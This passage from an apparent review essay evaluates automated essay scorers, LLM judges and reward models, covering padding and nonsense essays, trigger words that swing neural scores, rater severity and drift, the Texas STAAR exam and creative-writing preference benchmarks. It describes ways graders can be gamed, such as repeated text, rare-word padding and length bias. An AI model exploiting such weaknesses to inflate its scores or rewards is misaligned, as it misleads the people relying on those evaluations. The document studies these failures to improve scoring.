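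They also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between the words of an essay. On four of the five tasks, BABEL's most cohesive essays only matched the students' least cohesive ones, but on the task with two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably. This approach might catch nonsense that BABEL didn't generate, but it would probably miss padding that stays on the subject, because the words in it are related in meaning.

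### Would it catch a coached student?

In a 2020 reply, Perelman argued that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, because BABEL was meant to expose what e-rater rewards and no student can run it during an exam. But students can learn to inflate their prose and memorise long, rare words, and Perelman thinks the detector "almost certainly" won't catch them. He expects schools to teach bad writing if machines score important exams. He also thinks test-preparation companies already know what e-rater favours, which gives an advantage to students who can afford coaching.

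This is plausible, but neither side tested it. Researchers could do so by coaching some students in these tricks and comparing their scores, from both e-rater and human readers, with those of uncoached students of similar ability. Students would struggle to match BABEL's longest essays. Writing 950 words in half an hour takes about 32 words a minute with no pause for thought, so they would need to have memorised much of the text. Bejar and colleagues' results suggest that a memorised word list alone would do little to raise a score. A competent writer who adds a hundred words of waffle is a more realistic case, but the BABEL experiment doesn't show how much that writer would gain.

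The testers also reply that in high-stakes exams a human reads the essays too. Cahill and colleagues point out that ETS typically discards e-rater's score if it is far from the human rater's. ETS adds that trained readers can judge the quality of an argument and whether its facts are right. Perelman reports that human readers at Brooklyn College noticed coaching in a batch of placement essays that repeated the same connecting words in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. NCTE has less faith in human raters because it believes testing programmes train them to score like computers, for example by telling them not to judge whether information is accurate.

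How well the human reader protects the final score also depends on how the exam combines the human and machine scores. Under the GRE's check rule, e-rater's score never counts towards the result. But according to a 2020 ETS web page quoted by Perelman, the GRE averages the two scores if they closely agree. The two accounts may describe different periods.

Either rule would stop a BABEL essay, since the human score would be very low and the disagreement would bring in a second reader. But averaging gives less protection against moderate padding. Suppose a human gives an essay a 4, and padding raises e-rater's score from 4 to 4.5. If those scores still count as close agreement, averaging them gives the student an extra quarter of a point.

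*Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) mentions public schools in Ohio that used automatic scores with no human involved, so a student who gamed the scoring would keep the mark.

### Did neural networks solve the problem?

Neural scorers can be fooled too, even though they have no explicit feature for length or rare words. The robustness toolkit for which 200 people scored altered essays also tested five automated scorers on the same kinds of essays. Four of the scorers were neural, and all five had trained on ASAP. The alterations changed up to a quarter of each essay, for example by adding false statements, parts of famous speeches or unrelated lines from Wikipedia. On average, unrelated content raised the automated scores. On a scale from 1 to 10, the human raters took off about three or four points for the alterations,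 while the automated scorers took off at most two and on some tests added about one.

To find out why, Singla and colleagues tested three neural scorers on ASAP essays. They used a method that divides an essay's predicted score among its words, then deleted the words that contributed least. After they removed a quarter of the words, a scorer built on BERT kept at least 95% of its original agreement with human raters. Another scorer's marks changed by less than 1% when the essays lost 40% of their words. The remaining text was often ungrammatical.

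The researchers conclude that these scorers behave like "bag-of-words" models, which use the words an essay contains but ignore how they fit together. Page's program from the 1960s largely ignored word order too. Unlike e-rater's scores, though, theirs don't seem to depend much on length as such, since they hardly changed when a quarter of the essay was removed. They depend mostly on particular words, and the rest of the essay has little effect.

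The same scorers could also be too sensitive to small changes. Singla and colleagues could shift the predicted score of a 350-word essay by 50 percentage points by adding three words. These words had usually appeared in many training essays with a particular score, so the scorers had learned to associate them with that score. An ordinary student would have trouble finding such words without access to the scorer, but the experiment shows that a neural network can learn proxies that no human designer would have chosen.

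Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) found in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer* that programs that score the content of short answers were also surprisingly vulnerable to nonsense.

### Do LLM scorers still reward padding?

Copying and pasting text, much the same trick that worked best in 2001, still worked against at least one modern scorer. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Ravindran and Choi in which repeating the whole text raised the scores given by a transformer-based scorer by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

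Walsh and Ivan got the opposite result with a newer system, which scores short answers about how to handle difficult situations, such as a quarrel between two students leading a group project. GPT-5 models first label whether an answer shows certain behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve the conflict. A regression then turns these labels into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 real answers in several ways and scored them again.

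| Version of the answer | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 |
| Added a sentence naming the skill the question tests | 62 | 3.09 |
| Added a description of the situation | 96 | 3.12 |
| Added a stock phrase about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 |
| Reworded with harder words | 49 | 3.22 |
| Reworded with the simplest words and sentences | 42 | 2.89 |

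Repeating an answer lowered its score, and restating the situation made answers 77% longer without changing their scores. The system's design probably helps, because repetition doesn't show any new behaviour. The stock phrase raised scores a little, but it was at least relevant to the question. The system also gave low scores to good answers that the researchers had paired with the wrong question. These averaged 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill and 2.38 when it tested the same skill, so an answer that shows the right general behaviour can still get some credit for a question it doesn't address.

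The test's designers didn't want writing quality to affect scores, but versions with harder wording scored a tenth of a point higher than the original, and the simplest versions scored two tenths lower. These effects are small, and the simplest versions were also the shortest, so simplifying may have removed some content too.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one system that scores answers of about 50 words, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test. An essay exam can't copy the approach entirely, because vocabulary is part of what it should measure. Its scorer would have to reward rare words only when they are well chosen, which is much harder than ignoring vocabulary altogether.

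Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, examined the internals of 25 smaller LLMs to see whether they judge different aspects of writing separately. All were base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. The models scored 75 responses from a Taiwanese test of college students' English.

The researchers had another LLM worsen good responses on one criterion at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. They compared a model's internal activity on the original and worsened responses, which gave them a "direction" for each criterion. They then added a direction to the model's activity while it scored a response with a known weakness. If the model judged grammar separately, the grammar direction should raise the score of a response with bad grammar more than the vocabulary direction does.

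The directions for five of the six criteria raised scores, by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average. But the direction that matched the weakness raised scores by less than 0.01 points more than the others did, so the models seem to rely largely on a single overall estimate of quality. The direction for spelling and punctuation had the strongest general effect. The one for the relevance of the argument had no detectable effect, which is worrying because BABEL's essays have no argument.

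Huang and colleagues write that their results suggest, but do not show, that the models depend more on surface features than on the overall quality of the writing. The models may also have picked up a habit from human raters, who often let their general impression of a text influence their scores on every criterion. The study didn't test padded essays, rare words or nonsense. The models were also rather poor scorers. Their scores had a median correlation of .41 with human scores, and the largest model had only about 10 billion parameters. A larger model that has learned to follow a rubric might well behave differently.

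## Why can high agreement with human raters hide these failures?

Suppose human raters give essays scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and a machine scores each essay one point higher than they do. This machine would look good on several standard statistics.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 |
| Agreement within one point | 100% |
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| QWK | .71 |
| Standardised mean difference | .89 |

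A constant extra point leaves the correlation perfect and lowers QWK, but not by much. The average squared disagreement is 1. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, it would be 3.5, the sum of the variance of the human scores (1.25), the variance of the machine scores (1.25), and the squared gap between their averages (1). QWK is therefore 1 − 1/3.5, or about .71. That is nearly as high as the agreement between two human raters of GRE issue essays, so a developer might well accept this machine. Yet with a pass mark of 3, it would pass three quarters of the writers, while the human raters would pass half.

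The same mistake is even harder to see on a longer scale. If the raters used every score from 1 to 10 equally often and the machine again added a point, QWK would be .94, because the extra point is smaller relative to the wider spread of scores.

High agreement can also hide a large but rare error. Suppose a machine matches the raters on 99 out of 100 essays but gives a 4 to the other one, a piece of nonsense that deserves a 1. Its exact agreement is 99% and its QWK is .96. Those figures are accurate for that batch of essays, but they would no longer hold if writers found out that such nonsense earns a 4 and a fifth of them began to produce it.

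### Severity, halo and drift

Educational researchers have long studied how human raters go wrong, and they have names for the main errors. A machine that always adds a point makes the error they call leniency, the opposite of severity.

Halo occurs when a rater's general impression of a text influences the scores for separate criteria. For example, if an essay deserves a 5 for ideas and a 1 for spelling, a rater with a strong halo might give it a 3 for each. The total is 6 either way, so comparing total scores would not reveal the error, but the pupil could not tell from the scores that spelling was the problem.

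Drift is a change in a rater's standards over time. If a rater is fair on Monday and harsh by Friday, high agreement measured on Monday is not evidence that Friday's essays were scored fairly.

Raters can also differ in how much of the scale they use. A rater who gives nearly every text a 3, 4 or 5 out of 7 shows centrality, which makes good and bad texts look more alike than they are.

### A model that separates the rater from the text

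Unlike generalizability theory, the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989, gives each rater a separate severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it like this:

log[P(n,i,j,k) / P(n,i,j,k−1)] = θ(n) − δ(i) − ρ(j) − τ(j,k)

P(n,i,j,k) is the probability that rater j gives text n score k on criterion i. The left side is the logarithm of the ratio of this probability to the probability of the next score down, k−1. On the right, θ(n) is the quality of the text, δ(i) is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and ρ(j) is the rater's severity. The threshold τ(j,k) is how hard it is to get from score k−1 to score k with this rater. Centrality, a rater's tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, also shows up as an unusual pattern of thresholds.

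For example, suppose a text has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the step from 3 to 4 has a threshold of 0.5. With a rater of average severity (0), the right side is 0.5. If this rater gives either a 3 or a 4, the chance of a 4 is about 62%. With a harsh rater whose severity is 1, the right side is −0.5 and the chance of a 4 drops to about 38%. A computer finds the values that best fit many such scores, and the resulting estimate of θ describes the text with the rater's severity removed.

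This works only if the raters score some of the same texts. If one team reads only stories and another reads only letters, low scores for the stories could come from harsh raters or poor stories, and the model can't separate the two causes.

### Correcting OpenAI's summary ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings from a 2020 OpenAI study of summarisation. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models trained in different ways. Human writers were another source, as were the first three sentences of each article.

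The accuracy ratings show that a single agreement figure can be misleading. Two raters scoring the same summary gave the same score 68.5% of the time, but they were more than a point apart 22.6% of the time, and their QWK was only .50. Most of the accuracy scores were 7s, so two raters could often match without being good at telling accurate summaries from inaccurate ones.

Some raters were consistently lenient and others consistently severe. Rater 10 was severe and also tended to stay in the middle of the scale. By raw average, the best language model was T5, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two human-feedback models ranked highest, ahead of T5 and even the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages might lead developers to choose the wrong system.

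That is possible, but there are reasons to doubt the new ranking. A simpler model with no terms for raters had already moved the larger human-feedback model from third to second, so rater severity can't explain the whole change. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a uniformly harsh rater should have lowered every system's scores by about the same amount and left the order unchanged. And the researchers fitted the Rasch model separately for each system because they could not estimate a version covering all the systems together. Separate fits may not share a zero point, so comparing their results is risky. The researchers call their work a proof of concept. It does show that the winner can depend on how one handles the raters, which is a problem when developers use such ratings to decide whether a training method worked.

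### Twelve LLM judges, one set of essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested LLM judges the way human raters are tested. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, on the exam's 0 to 1,000 scale. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from the persuasive and narrative ASAP prompts. Each judge scored every essay at least three times. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data.

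On the Brazilian essays, all 12 judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56, but their average scores differed by as much as 219 points. Here are five of the judges.

| Judge | Average compared with humans | Correlation | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | .38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | .33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | .35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | .18 |
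| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | .25 |

Someone who picked the judge with the highest correlation would get Opus 4.6, which took 147 points off each essay on average. QWK also doesn't indicate whether a judge scores too high or too low, or by how much.

These correlations are too moderate to show that *high* agreement can hide severity. The human scores came from essay-correction websites that published one set of scores per essay and nothing about the raters, which probably lowered the correlations. The English essays are better evidence because two trained raters scored each one. On the story about laughter, the best judge's correlation with one human rater was .69, while the correlation between the two humans was .62. Yet the judges' average scores on that prompt were 1% to 25% of the scale below the human average. Across the four prompts, the gap between the harshest and most lenient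 judge was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two human raters differed by 1% or less. A range over 11 judges will naturally be wider than a gap between two people, but comparing standard deviations, which is fairer, still showed 8 to 15 times as much variation among the judges.

A judge's severity also changed from task to task. On the story about patience, every judge scored at least 24% of the scale too low. On the laughter story, 9 of the 11 were within 10%. Both prompts ask for narratives, so a correction that works for one story prompt could be badly wrong for another. The prompts also differ in scoring scale and pupils' ages, so the cause isn't clear. Even rewording the English scoring instructions reshuffled the ranking of judges by severity, though rewording the Portuguese ones hardly changed it.

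Two of Sunkavalli's hypotheses about severity failed, including the one that correcting for it would change which judges agree best with humans. Some neighbours in the ranking swapped places, but the largest swap involved a QWK difference of .029, and chance alone could produce differences of up to about .107. The test therefore gives no evidence that severity matters for choosing between judges, although it matters a great deal for a pass mark. The test could have missed any effect smaller than about .11.

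The other failed hypothesis was about drift, the change that can occur in a hosted model when its provider releases a new version. Sunkavalli expected drift to alter severity but not agreement. All five version changes did alter severity.

| Version change | Shift in average score | QWK before | QWK after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | .32 | .36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | .36 | .25 |
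| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | .36 | .35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | .18 | .33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | .38 | .38 |

But agreement also changed measurably in four of the five cases, so anyone tracking QWK would have had some warning. The exception is Llama, probably because its old and new versions missed the human average by similar amounts in opposite directions. The old version scored 30 points above it and the new one 40 points below.

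The results on halo are unsettled. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the judges had more halo than trained raters, but it compared judges of Brazilian essays with raters of American ones. A later check that used the same essays and criteria for both groups found no sign that the judges had more. Asking for each criterion's score in a separate request roughly halved the judges' halo.

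### Can a few human-scored essays fix a judge?

Sunkavalli also tested a remedy, but added this test after registering the study, so the results are exploratory. People and the judge both score a small set of "anchor" essays. The judge's offset is the average of its score minus the human score on these essays. Researchers then subtract this offset from all the judge's other scores.

Without any correction, the judges' typical error (the root mean square) was 191 points on essays outside the anchor set. Correcting the judges with ten anchor essays reduced it to 167, and using a hundred reduced it to 160. A method that also stretches or squeezes the judge's scale reduced it to 154. Ten essays provide most of the improvement, but most of the error remains because a single offset can't correct a judge that overrates some essays and underrates others. Some of the remaining error must also come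 from the human scores.

A single offset can't fully correct a judge's scores if the judge is harsher on good essays than on weak ones. All 11 judges showed this pattern on two of the English prompts. The pattern was absent on a third and mostly reversed on the laughter story.

The effect on pass-or-fail decisions was much larger. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. Correction with a hundred anchors cut that share to 10%, but raised the share of essays wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the essays were still misclassified, and Sunkavalli considers none of the judges fit to make such decisions alone.

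Anchors are better suited to catching a version change. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would usually have revealed four of the five shifts. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift in Opus, would have taken about 100 essays. Averaging repeated scores from one judge can't replace anchors, because it makes the score steadier but no closer to the human score.

### The Texas STAAR exam

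Disputes over automated scores have reached a very large scale in Texas, where the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) has used an automated engine to score written answers since December 2023. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes a "hybrid" system. The engine scores every English-language answer first, and at least a quarter then go to human scorers, whose scores replace the engine's. Some are chosen at random. Others go to humans because they look unusual or because the engine's estimate of its own reliability is low, often for answers on the border between two scores.

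Schools can pay to have a person rescore an answer, and they get the fee back if the score changes. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that requests for the reading exams rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The latest round raised more than 13,300 scores. The computer had originally given 58% of those scores, and people had given the rest.

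We can't tell whether the computer or the human raters made more mistakes without knowing how many of the 2026 rescoring requests concerned each. The computer scores more answers than people do. The Texas Education Agency's own study, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, reports that the engine alone scored 72% of that spring's 9.7 million reading and writing answers. If the 2026 requests had the same mix, and each concerned one score, rescoring raised about 17% of the engine's scores and 31% of the human ones. If the requests were instead split evenly, it raised about 24% of the engine's scores and 17% of the human ones.

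Even the real split wouldn't settle the matter, because the state sends the harder answers to people. Two careful readers will often disagree about a borderline answer, so a second reading should change more human scores than machine scores even if the human scorers are just as good. In 2024, pairs of human raters gave the same score for an essay's ideas or its language conventions only 60% to 74% of the time, depending on the question.

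Schools also choose which tests to send back, and the refund gives them a reason to pick those whose scores look too low. In 2025, the Dallas school district sent in 5,420 tests and 35% received higher scores, according to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). That is worrying for Dallas pupils, but it doesn't mean a third of all Texas scores are too low.

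The state defends its hybrid scoring system partly on grounds of money and time. An agency spokesperson told Menchaca that scoring by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. The spokesperson also said the hybrid system "keeps human judgment at the center of scoring". Officials stress that the engine isn't generative AI and doesn't learn from one answer to the next. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) adds that fewer than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers changed score. That figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because schools asked for only a small share of the answers to be rescored, and the other scores had no chance to change.

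The random sample is much better evidence, because nobody chose its answers for looking wrong. On short answers in 2024, the engine matched the final human score 87% of the time on average, while two human raters matched each other 85% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the engine, because part of the sample had been used to train it and some of the final scores came from experts who had settled disagreements. Still, the sample gives little sign that the engine is generally worse than human raters.

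The same study includes a small, real example of the machine that adds a point. On one third-grade reading question, scored from 0 to 2, the engine's QWK with human raters was .81, higher than the .79 between two humans. But the engine's average score was 0.91, compared with the human average of 0.81. Its scores were too high by .13 standard deviations, just within the state's limit of .15. On the third-graders' essays, its scores for language conventions were too low, averaging 1.39 out of 4, compared with 1.54 from human raters.

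Human scoring rules can also fail on a large scale. In September 2026, Texas gave about 27,200 pupils extra credit for very short typed answers, none of which the engine had scored, as The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports. The original rules could be too strict about misspelled answers, such as "ferst" for "first".

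## How do reward models and LLM judges perform on unfamiliar kinds of task?

A school system knows which essay questions it will set, but a chatbot's grader may have to score a limerick, a eulogy and a letter to the tax office. Accuracy here usually means how often a grader, given two answers, picks the one people preferred, so guessing gets about 50%.

*RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes three families: scalar reward models, which give each answer a single number; generative reward models; and LLM judges, which have had no special training for the task.

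### Early tests

In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained scalar reward models on one kind of task and tested them on another, in 69 combinations. A model trained to tell good Python programs from bad ones picked the better answer to 84% of questions about US history.

Despite this apparently excellent transfer, other combinations showed that the models hadn't learned to check whether an answer follows the instruction. For example, the instruction might be to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, with a note that anyone who uses them gets $100. Models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the answer with capital letters.

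Across all 69 combinations, the main reward model was right 66% of the time. It agreed 70% of the time with a much cruder rule, which picks whichever answer is more predictable to a language model. Good answers to ordinary questions tend to be predictable, so this rule works for both Python and history, but it fails when the right answer is unusual. The reward model didn't agree with the rule much more often when the rule had worked well on its training task, so it probably hadn't simply learned the rule from that task.

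A few combinations changed only the setting of a task. For example, one of the 15 combinations that the researchers kept as a harder benchmark went from history textbooks to fiction about a character who is supposed to know history.

LLM judges had similar trouble after narrow training. Several teams had fine-tuned small models as judges and reported results close to GPT-4's. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four of these judges on unfamiliar material. One, JudgeLM, scored 82% on its own test set, where GPT-4 scored 84%. On conversations with several turns, the four scored between 49% and 55%, and GPT-4 scored 67%. On pairs of answers in which the wrong one was more fluent or longer, all four did worse than guessing, scoring between 17% and 47%, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%.

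Fine-tuning also seems to have made the judges less responsive to new instructions. When the researchers asked two of them to judge one quality, such as factual accuracy, the results were about the same as with the original instructions.

### Eight genres in two languages

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues; released October 2025, revised January 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which tests graders on 51 kinds of writing in eight genres. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every request. A filter removed about 15% of the answers for problems such as bad grammar or false statements. Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair of answers entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one and the scores were at least a point apart.

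This produced 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. Neither answer in a pair should contain an obvious mistake, so a grader has to recognise better writing and can't just look for errors. The table gives average accuracy, with the range across models in brackets.

| Type of grader | Models | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 4 | 52% (47–63) | 53% (51–56) |
| Generative reward models | 3 | 67% (57–82) | 62% (50–73) |
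| LLM judges | 14 | 55% (46–69) | 52% (42–63) |

Across both languages, the scalar models averaged 52.7%, and the LLM judges, which were 2025 models such as Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, averaged 53.9%. Ying and colleagues note that reward models reach 95% on a well-known benchmark of more objective tasks. They conclude that these models mostly learn to detect errors, and that judging style may require explicit reasoning.

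The evidence for the second conclusion is weak. The 81.8% that the paper's abstract reports for generative reward models is the English score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The three generative models average about 65% across both languages, and the weakest got 57% and 50%, no better than a typical scalar model. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists another model that reasons before it scores, RRM-7B, at 44.7% on the same benchmark, although its genre scores appear to cover only the Chinese pairs. LLM judges that reason at length also did no better than the other judges.

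The results for scalar models have problems too. Nvidia built one of the four, AceMath-7B, to score solutions to maths problems, so it is an odd choice for judging poems. Its English scores also match those of a much larger model, Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, to one decimal place in seven of the eight genres and in the average. In the eighth genre, functional documents, the two differ by exactly one point (48.0% and 49.0%). At least one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake. But leaving out both rows only raises the scalar average from 52.7% to 54.9%, so the main finding still holds.

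Some individual models did much better than the averages suggest. RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar model, scored 62.6% in English, and the best LLM judge, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored 68.7%. By comparison, a grader that guesses on 1,200 pairs will score between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time.

### Does accuracy depend on the genre?

Ying and colleagues also stress how much a model's accuracy changes from genre to genre, but the most extreme scores come from very small groups of pairs. On Chinese poetry, AceMath got 18.2% and Skywork-Gemma got 81.8%. Nearly all the scores for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, so it apparently has only 11 pairs, although the paper gives a minimum of 20 per category. That would mean AceMath was right on 2 pairs and Skywork-Gemma on 9. Tossing a coin 11 times gives a result at least that lopsided about once in 15 tries, so a few such scores are unsurprising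 among 21 models and eight genres.

Averaging the published scores of all 14 LLM judges gives a steadier picture.

| Genre | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Functional documents | 62% | 46% |
| Promotional writing | 60% | 38% |
| Non-fiction | 56% | 61% |
| Fiction | 53% | 66% |
| Humour | 49% | 45% |
| Poetry | 65% | 56% |
| Scripts | 32% | 62% |
| Role-play | 50% | 47% |

Scripts were by far the hardest genre in English and the second easiest in Chinese, but the scores suggest that these rankings rest on only 23 English pairs and 11 Chinese ones. Comparing Chinese fiction with Chinese promotional writing is more informative, because each seems to have more than 100 pairs. All 14 judges did better on the fiction than on the promotional writing, by 17 to 38 points, which is too consistent to be luck. The judges did better on promotional writing in English, however. The kind of text therefore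 matters a great deal, but the name of the genre isn't enough to predict a judge's accuracy. The two languages had different annotators and partly different requests, and either could explain the reversal.

The 38% is also well below the roughly 50% a judge would get by guessing which Chinese advertisement was better, so these judges must have been responding to something the annotators disliked. The order of the two answers could also have played a part, since the paper doesn't mention testing the judges with the order reversed.

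Length may also influence the results. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of them, says the same. But the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are much closer, at 962 and 792, so a minority of very long texts accounts for most of the gap. The lengths of the preferred texts also vary three times as much as those of the rejected texts. A program that always picked the longer text might well beat guessing, just as an essay scorer that uses only length can agree with human raters. Without that program's score, it is hard to tell how much of RM-R1's 81.8% reflects taste.

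### Why did another benchmark favour scalar models?

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) reported that scalar models held up on writing while generative ones did markedly worse. Its benchmark differs in measuring whether a text suits the person who asked for it.

Language models wrote four answers, in different styles, to each of 1,097 requests, 253 of which were for writing. Other models then wrote four detailed versions of each request, each meant to suit exactly one of the answers. A good grader should prefer a different answer for each version. In one example, someone drafting a legal document needs a strict definition of armed robbery, while someone running a safety workshop for teenagers needs a chatty explanation.

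Under this design, a grader cannot raise its score by preferring long answers. Each answer is right for one version of the request and wrong for the other three, so a grader that always ranks the four answers in the same order, whatever the request, gets exactly 50% of the comparisons right.

| Grader | Chat | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 73% | 68% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 67% | 63% |
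| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers | 72% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four answers | 70% | 65% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring answers one by one | 64% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring answers one by one | 59% | 43% |

The two large LLMs lost five to seven points on writing when they ranked the answers, only slightly more than the scalar models did, but 12 and 16 points when they scored each answer separately. Those scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the benchmark counts a tie as a mistake. A judge that gives both answers the same score in 40% of comparisons, and is right in 70% of the rest, would have an accuracy of 42%. So DeepSeek's 43% may mean that it gave most of the texts similar scores, much like a human rater who stays in the middle of the scale. Zhou and Li suspect that long texts distract generative graders, since the writing answers were the longest, but they didn't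 test this.

The large LLMs' rankings were less stable, though. Zhou and Li reworded each request twice and checked whether a grader still put the four answers in the same order. On writing, the best scalar model kept the same order 55% of the time and Qwen3-235B only 10%. They also reshuffled the answers before each LLM ranking, so some of that instability may come from the order in which the LLM saw them.

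The two benchmarks conflict partly because their papers classify models differently. Zhou and Li's "generative" models are general LLMs given instructions, which Ying and colleagues would count as LLM judges. *RMGAP* includes no specially trained model like RM-R1, so its results can't contradict RM-R1's high score.

The choice of scalar models explains less. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 53% on the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench and 63% on the writing part of *RMGAP*, while RM-Mistral-7B scored 63% on the first and 50% on the second. However, RM-Mistral-7B seems to be the scalar model that kept the same ranking less than 1% of the time after rewording. Even a reward model that judges writing poorly should be fairly stable, so this looks more like a faulty run.

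Text length can't explain much of the difference either, because the texts in both benchmarks are roughly 1,100 words long. The writing requests also overlap, since many of Zhou and Li's came from WritingPreferenceBench. The most likely reason is that the benchmarks test different skills. Reward models are trained on a lot of instruction-following data, so they can probably judge whether a text fits a request more easily than which of two fitting texts is better written. Zhou and Li's labels also come from language models, with people checking a 20% sample, and machine-made differences in style may be easier to spot than real ones.

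### Does training on stories help?

The obvious remedy for a general grader that struggles with stories is to train it on stories. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where readers vote for the ones they like. Nearly all of these pairs were from before 2023, and the researchers tested the models on 2,480 newer pairs.

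Votes are a crude measure of quality because a story that appears early has more time to collect them. The researchers therefore used only pairs in which the later story had more votes. The longer story won 65% of these pairs, so they removed pairs until it won only half. A model trained without this length balancing usually preferred the longer story, and its accuracy levelled off at 70%.

In the July 2025 results, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the voters 58% of the time as an ordinary LLM judge and 78% of the time after training as a scalar reward model. A trained generative model did about as well as the scalar one. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the voters 73% of the time.

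*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, May 2026) set a harder test. The grader has to pick the best of four stories, so guessing gets 25%. Eight existing scalar reward models scored between 15% and 50%, and four did worse than guessing. In 45% of the test items, a person wrote the best story and language models wrote the other three, and the existing graders tended to score the machine-written ones higher. The researchers then trained two models on about 100,000 pairs of stories. Qwen3-8B improved from 53.5% to 75.0% and Llama-3.1-8B from 24.3% to 61.4%. GPT-4o, the best judge without this training, got 66.3%.

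In an earlier, failed attempt, Xia and colleagues used human stories as the good examples and machine-written ones as the bad examples, and the resulting model scored under 30%. They suspect that it learned superficial differences between human and machine prose. If so, those differences didn't carry over to the test, because a model that always picked the human story would have scored at least 45%. For the final version, they had a language model write the good examples with a human continuation as a guide.

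The 75% needs some caution because the labels for items with only machine-written stories may largely reflect what LLMs like. Four LLMs first scored the stories in these items. When they largely agreed, annotators only checked the LLMs' order and kept it if they couldn't decide. When the researchers later tried a standard method of scoring stories with an LLM, it picked the "best" story in 94% of these items, but in only 54% of the items with a human story. In a separate and more reassuring experiment, people ranked 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and the trained models' choices usually ranked at least as high as those of other reward models.

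*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs that professional screenwriters had judged. The table compares the best story-trained grader with the best untrained judge in each of the three tests.

| Test | Guessing | Best untrained judge | Best story-trained grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories, July 2025 | 50% | 73% | 78% |
| Screenwriters' choices, January 2026 | 50% | 62% | 68% |
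| Best of four stories, May 2026 | 25% | 66% | 75% |

Models trained on stories beat the best untrained judge by five to nine points each time, even though they were fairly small. Essay scorers get a similar advantage from training on essays that answer the same prompt as the ones they will score. Fein's and Xia's training stories came partly from the same forum as their test stories, so the gains could be smaller on stories written for other readers.

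The tests support different conclusions about which type of reward model to train. Scalar and generative models tied on the Reddit stories, but on the screenwriters' pairs, Li and colleagues' best scalar model got only 54%, compared with 68% for a generative model of the same size. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. Fein and colleagues had over 40,000 pairs with votes from readers, while Li and colleagues had about 4,000 from screenwriters and added pairs on which several LLMs agreed. Li and colleagues' generative model also learned from reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which a scalar model can't use in the same way.

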